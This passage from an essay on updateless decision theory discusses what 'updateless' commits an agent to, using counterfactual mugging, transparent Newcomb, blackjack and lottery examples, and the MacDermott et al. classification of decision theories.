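This definition fits UDT1.1 better than UDT1, which chooses an output only for the input it has received. In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the forum user Vladimir_M worked out why UDT1 can still be called updateless. UDT1 ignores any world that its present output doesn't affect. Vladimir_M thought this restriction "replaces the Bayesian updating", and cousin_it, who wrote the post, agreed.

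The restriction removes fewer worlds than conditioning does. Suppose the prior gives a probability of one half to a world where Omega never appears, and one quarter each to worlds where Omega's coin lands heads and tails. Conditioning on "Omega says tails" leaves only the tails world. UDT1 drops the world without Omega but keeps the heads world, because Omega's payment there depends on the output for "tails". Paying therefore raises the expected payoff by 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475.

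### Why not "policy selection"

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw decision problems as diagrams of causes and effects. They give the agent's decision, D, and the rule that produces it, R, separate places in the diagram. An updateful causal agent chooses the decision d that maximizes

E[U | do(D = d), observations]

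where E[U] is expected utility and "do" means setting something from outside, as an experimenter would. An updateless causal agent chooses the rule r that maximizes

E[U | do(R = r)]

In the second formula, unlike the first, the agent chooses a rule instead of a decision and doesn't condition on its observations. The term "policy selection" describes only the first difference. An agent that compares whole policies after conditioning on tails still values paying Omega at −$100, so it refuses. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observations would behave differently if it chose a rule instead of an action. They therefore prefer the term "updatelessness". Another reason for their choice is that UDT1 pays Omega even though it selects single outputs.

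The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, illustrates the advantage of being updateless. Agents that take both boxes whatever they see win $11,000 on average. If they could bind themselves beforehand to take only the second box when they see $1 million in it, they would average $990,010. An updateless agent averages the larger amount without binding itself.

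### Four possible commitments

The name "updateless" could commit a theory to any of four claims. Each claim adds something to the ones before it, although a theory could accept the third without the second.

| Possible commitment | Who accepts it | Who rejects it | Does paying Omega require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges policies from some prior | Everyone who defends a form of UDT | Defenders of the usual causal and evidential theories | Yes, on the usual assumptions |
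| It never revises that prior | Defenders of the replacement view | Macé and colleagues; Demski | No |
| It never revises its utility function | Defenders of the replacement view; many early writers, as a simplification | Ngo, in his proposal for choosing how values develop | No |
| It never acquires new beliefs | Some critics, as their reading of UDT | Yudkowsky, cousin_it and other defenders of UDT | No, and it would prevent the agent from responding to Omega |

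The first is all that LessWrong's current entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, asks for when it defines the best policy as the one that looks best by the agent's prior beliefs. It leaves open which prior that is. Some early discussions used a prior over all computer programs, but cousin_it didn't consider this part of "UDT proper" and thought the theory could run on any prior. To recommend paying Omega, a prior has to give heads a probability above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. (An updateful agent might also pay, for instance because it had bound itself to or because it thought it might exist only in Omega's imagination. The usual assumptions exclude both.)

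Cousin_it's post is about observations such as the fall of a coin. It doesn't cover an agent that thinks of a new possibility or finds a fault in its prior, although its description of weights on possible universes "that you never update at all" seems to support the second commitment. Paying Omega doesn't require a permanent prior. Suppose the agent decides, for reasons unrelated to the result, that it should have given heads a probability of 0.4 all along. Paying is now worth 0.4 × 10,000 − 0.6 × 100 = $3,940, so the agent still pays. The only revision it has to avoid is one made because the coin landed tails.

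In a LessWrong exchange about simulated universes, a critic asked whether a UDT agent must remain committed to the existence of all possible worlds whatever it sees. A defender asked whether the agent must also remain committed to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, and said that any system of reasoning needs some axioms. The critic replied that the defender presumably wasn't born believing in many worlds and must have been persuaded at some point. The defender is right that reasoning needs axioms, but it doesn't follow that those axioms can never change.

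Conditioning changes probabilities, so the word "updateless" doesn't obviously restrict utilities. The third commitment comes from the way Wei Dai wrote the algorithm, with a utility function coded into it. Whether an agent with new values pays Omega depends on those values. If each lost dollar now matters to it twice as much as before, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 200 = 4,900, so it pays. If it stops caring about what happens on heads, it refuses.

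### Why updateless agents can still learn

Another forum user, Vaniver, raised the fourth reading as an objection to cousin_it's post, writing that "a decision theory that ignores evidence is terrible". A blackjack player needs to know which cards she holds, and nobody should buy a lottery ticket they know has lost.

JGWeissman, another commenter, replied that UDT uses evidence to work out what a decision affects, possibly in several universes, instead of using it to learn about one universe. Cousin_it applied this to blackjack. How you play the cards you hold doesn't determine how you would have played others, so UDT recommends the same play as causal decision theory. Vaniver answered that checking for effects in other universes is harmless only if it takes no effort. That is a fair practical complaint, but cousin_it meant UDT to define what an agent should maximize, not to provide an efficient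 way of calculating it.

In the lottery, as with the urn, the best policy under a fixed prior can use evidence. Suppose someone offers you a $1 ticket that had one chance in a million of winning $500,000, but the draw is over and you can see the winning numbers.

| Policy | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always buy | −$0.50 |
| Never buy | $0 |
| Buy only if the numbers match | about $0.50 |

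The last policy is best, and the agent has to look at the numbers to follow it. One LessWrong commenter described updatelessness as a principle for designing a decision algorithm, not for executing one. An updateless agent still has to know which of the situations covered by its strategy it is in. Otherwise it couldn't carry out even the policy of paying when Omega asks.

Some defenders' statements encourage the misreading. In the exchange about simulations, one defender called subjective expectations "meaningless in UDT", and cousin_it wrote that the theory has no notion of probability apart from decision-making. The critic in that exchange replied that expectations can be treated as bets. An agent that buys only winning tickets bets just as someone who had learned the result would, and for most purposes this is enough to count as having acquired a belief.

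Nesov's contribution to the blackjack discussion is harder to reconcile with the replacement view. Correcting JGWeissman slightly, he wrote that observations change the decision problem, "replacing the agent part with a modified one", rather than constituting new knowledge. JGWeissman accepted this as another way of making the same point. So Nesov, one of UDT's inventors, described even an ordinary observation as replacing the old agent with a new one. This resembles the position of *You're Not One "You"*, but Nesov was describing which parts of the world a decision can affect, and he didn't suggest that the new agent wants anything different.

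### Whether the name emphasizes the wrong thing

A commenter on *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* argued that not updating is less central to UDT than the question of how algorithms influence one another. The commenter wrote the outcome of a decision as

W = C(A(O()))

where O is the process that produces the observation, A is the agent, and C is everything that turns the agent's action into an outcome. A sees only the result of O. But copies or predictions of A may occur inside either O or C, and the agent needs to know about them to understand what its choice affects. Updating on the observation deals at most with the part of the problem that concerns O. Any copies of the agent inside C are still there, and it still has to reason about them.

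The commenter's example is the absent-minded driver, who faces two identical exits and can't remember at either whether he has already passed one. At the first exit, his later decision is part of C, the process that leads to the outcome, while at the second, his earlier decision is part of O, the process that led to what he now observes. The problem of one decision depending on another is the same whether the other decision comes before or after the observation.

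The comment also points out that any agent that knows its decision problem has already updated on something. In Nesov's original problem, the agent hears of the game only when Omega describes it. Suppose the agent did not condition even on that description, and its prior gave equal chances to meeting Omega and Nomega, the being that rewards people for refusing Omega. A policy of paying would be worth 0.5 × 4,950 = $2,475 and one of refusing 0.5 × 10,000 = $5,000, so the agent would refuse. The standard argument for paying thus assumes that the agent has conditioned on the rules of the game but not on how the coin landed.

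An older version of LessWrong's entry, also called *Updateless Decision Theory*, emphasizes the same point as the commenter. It presents UDT as a response to the need to treat an agent as part of the world it acts in, whereas causal decision theory treats the decision as if nothing had caused it.

MacDermott and colleagues separate the two ingredients by classifying theories by whether they update and how they calculate a choice's consequences. The theories they call "functional" assume that all instances of a decision procedure change together. In the last column below, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

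| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

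Updatelessness makes no difference in the dilemma because the players observe nothing before they choose. The outcome there depends on whether an agent takes its own choice to bear on its copy's, which supports the commenter. But in the transparent version, agents following any of the three updateful theories take two boxes, and agents following any of the three updateless ones take one. The theories would divide in the same way over counterfactual mugging, where the name "updateless" describes exactly the feature that matters.

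### Partly updateless theories

Soto describes complete updatefulness and complete updatelessness as two extremes with infinitely many theories between them, which update on some kinds of information but not on others. These theories can't all be ranked from less to more updateless. For example, one agent might condition on coin tosses but not on the results of calculations, while another does the reverse.

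UDT1.1 is somewhere in between. In a comment added to cousin_it's thread thirteen years later, Wei Dai noted that it "is not updateless with regard to logical facts". Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can reason that the agent will simulate it, learn its prediction, and take both boxes regardless. So it leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million. The obvious remedy is to be updateless about logical facts too, but Wei Dai considers it an open problem how to do this without causing other difficulties.

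Soto explains why it is difficult to choose what to update on. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that works out the digit and conditions on it may refuse to pay, but an agent that ignores the digit can't use it for anything else. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't solve the problem. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent has already lost the benefit of not updating, and if it doesn't, the agent has simply decided in advance.

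A reader of Soto's essay proposed updating on computations but not on observations. An agent that did this would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would do badly if Omega often based its demands on mathematics, but the reader doubted that such cases would be common and was willing to accept the loss. Soto objected that philosophers have long disputed whether there is a sharp boundary between the two kinds of information, and that other agents might not respect the boundary even if it existed.

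### Whether a theory that revises its prior can keep the name

An agent that revises its prior can still be updateless by MacDermott and colleagues' definition. Under their formula, the agent must not condition on its observations, but it may have adopted its model at any time. A LessWrong commenter similarly distinguishes UDT, a specific proposal, from "updateless", which describes anything that doesn't respond to an observation by performing a Bayesian update and forgetting the other possible worlds. Open-minded updatelessness fits this description as long as the revised prior leaves out what the agent has observed.

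Alice's game of Chicken is less clear-cut, because an observation prompts her revision. She can fairly call herself updateless if the dare only gave her the idea of crazy predictors. But if it also raised the probability she assigns to them, she has partly updated.

Demski describes an agent that judges policies by the beliefs it held a year earlier. It is updateless only about what it learned in that year, so "partly updateless" is a more accurate name for it than "updateless".

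The qualifier "open-minded" is useful because an agent that revises its prior may not be dynamically consistent. A reader who saw only "updateless" might expect that if the agent plans on Monday to pay Omega, it will still plan to on Wednesday.
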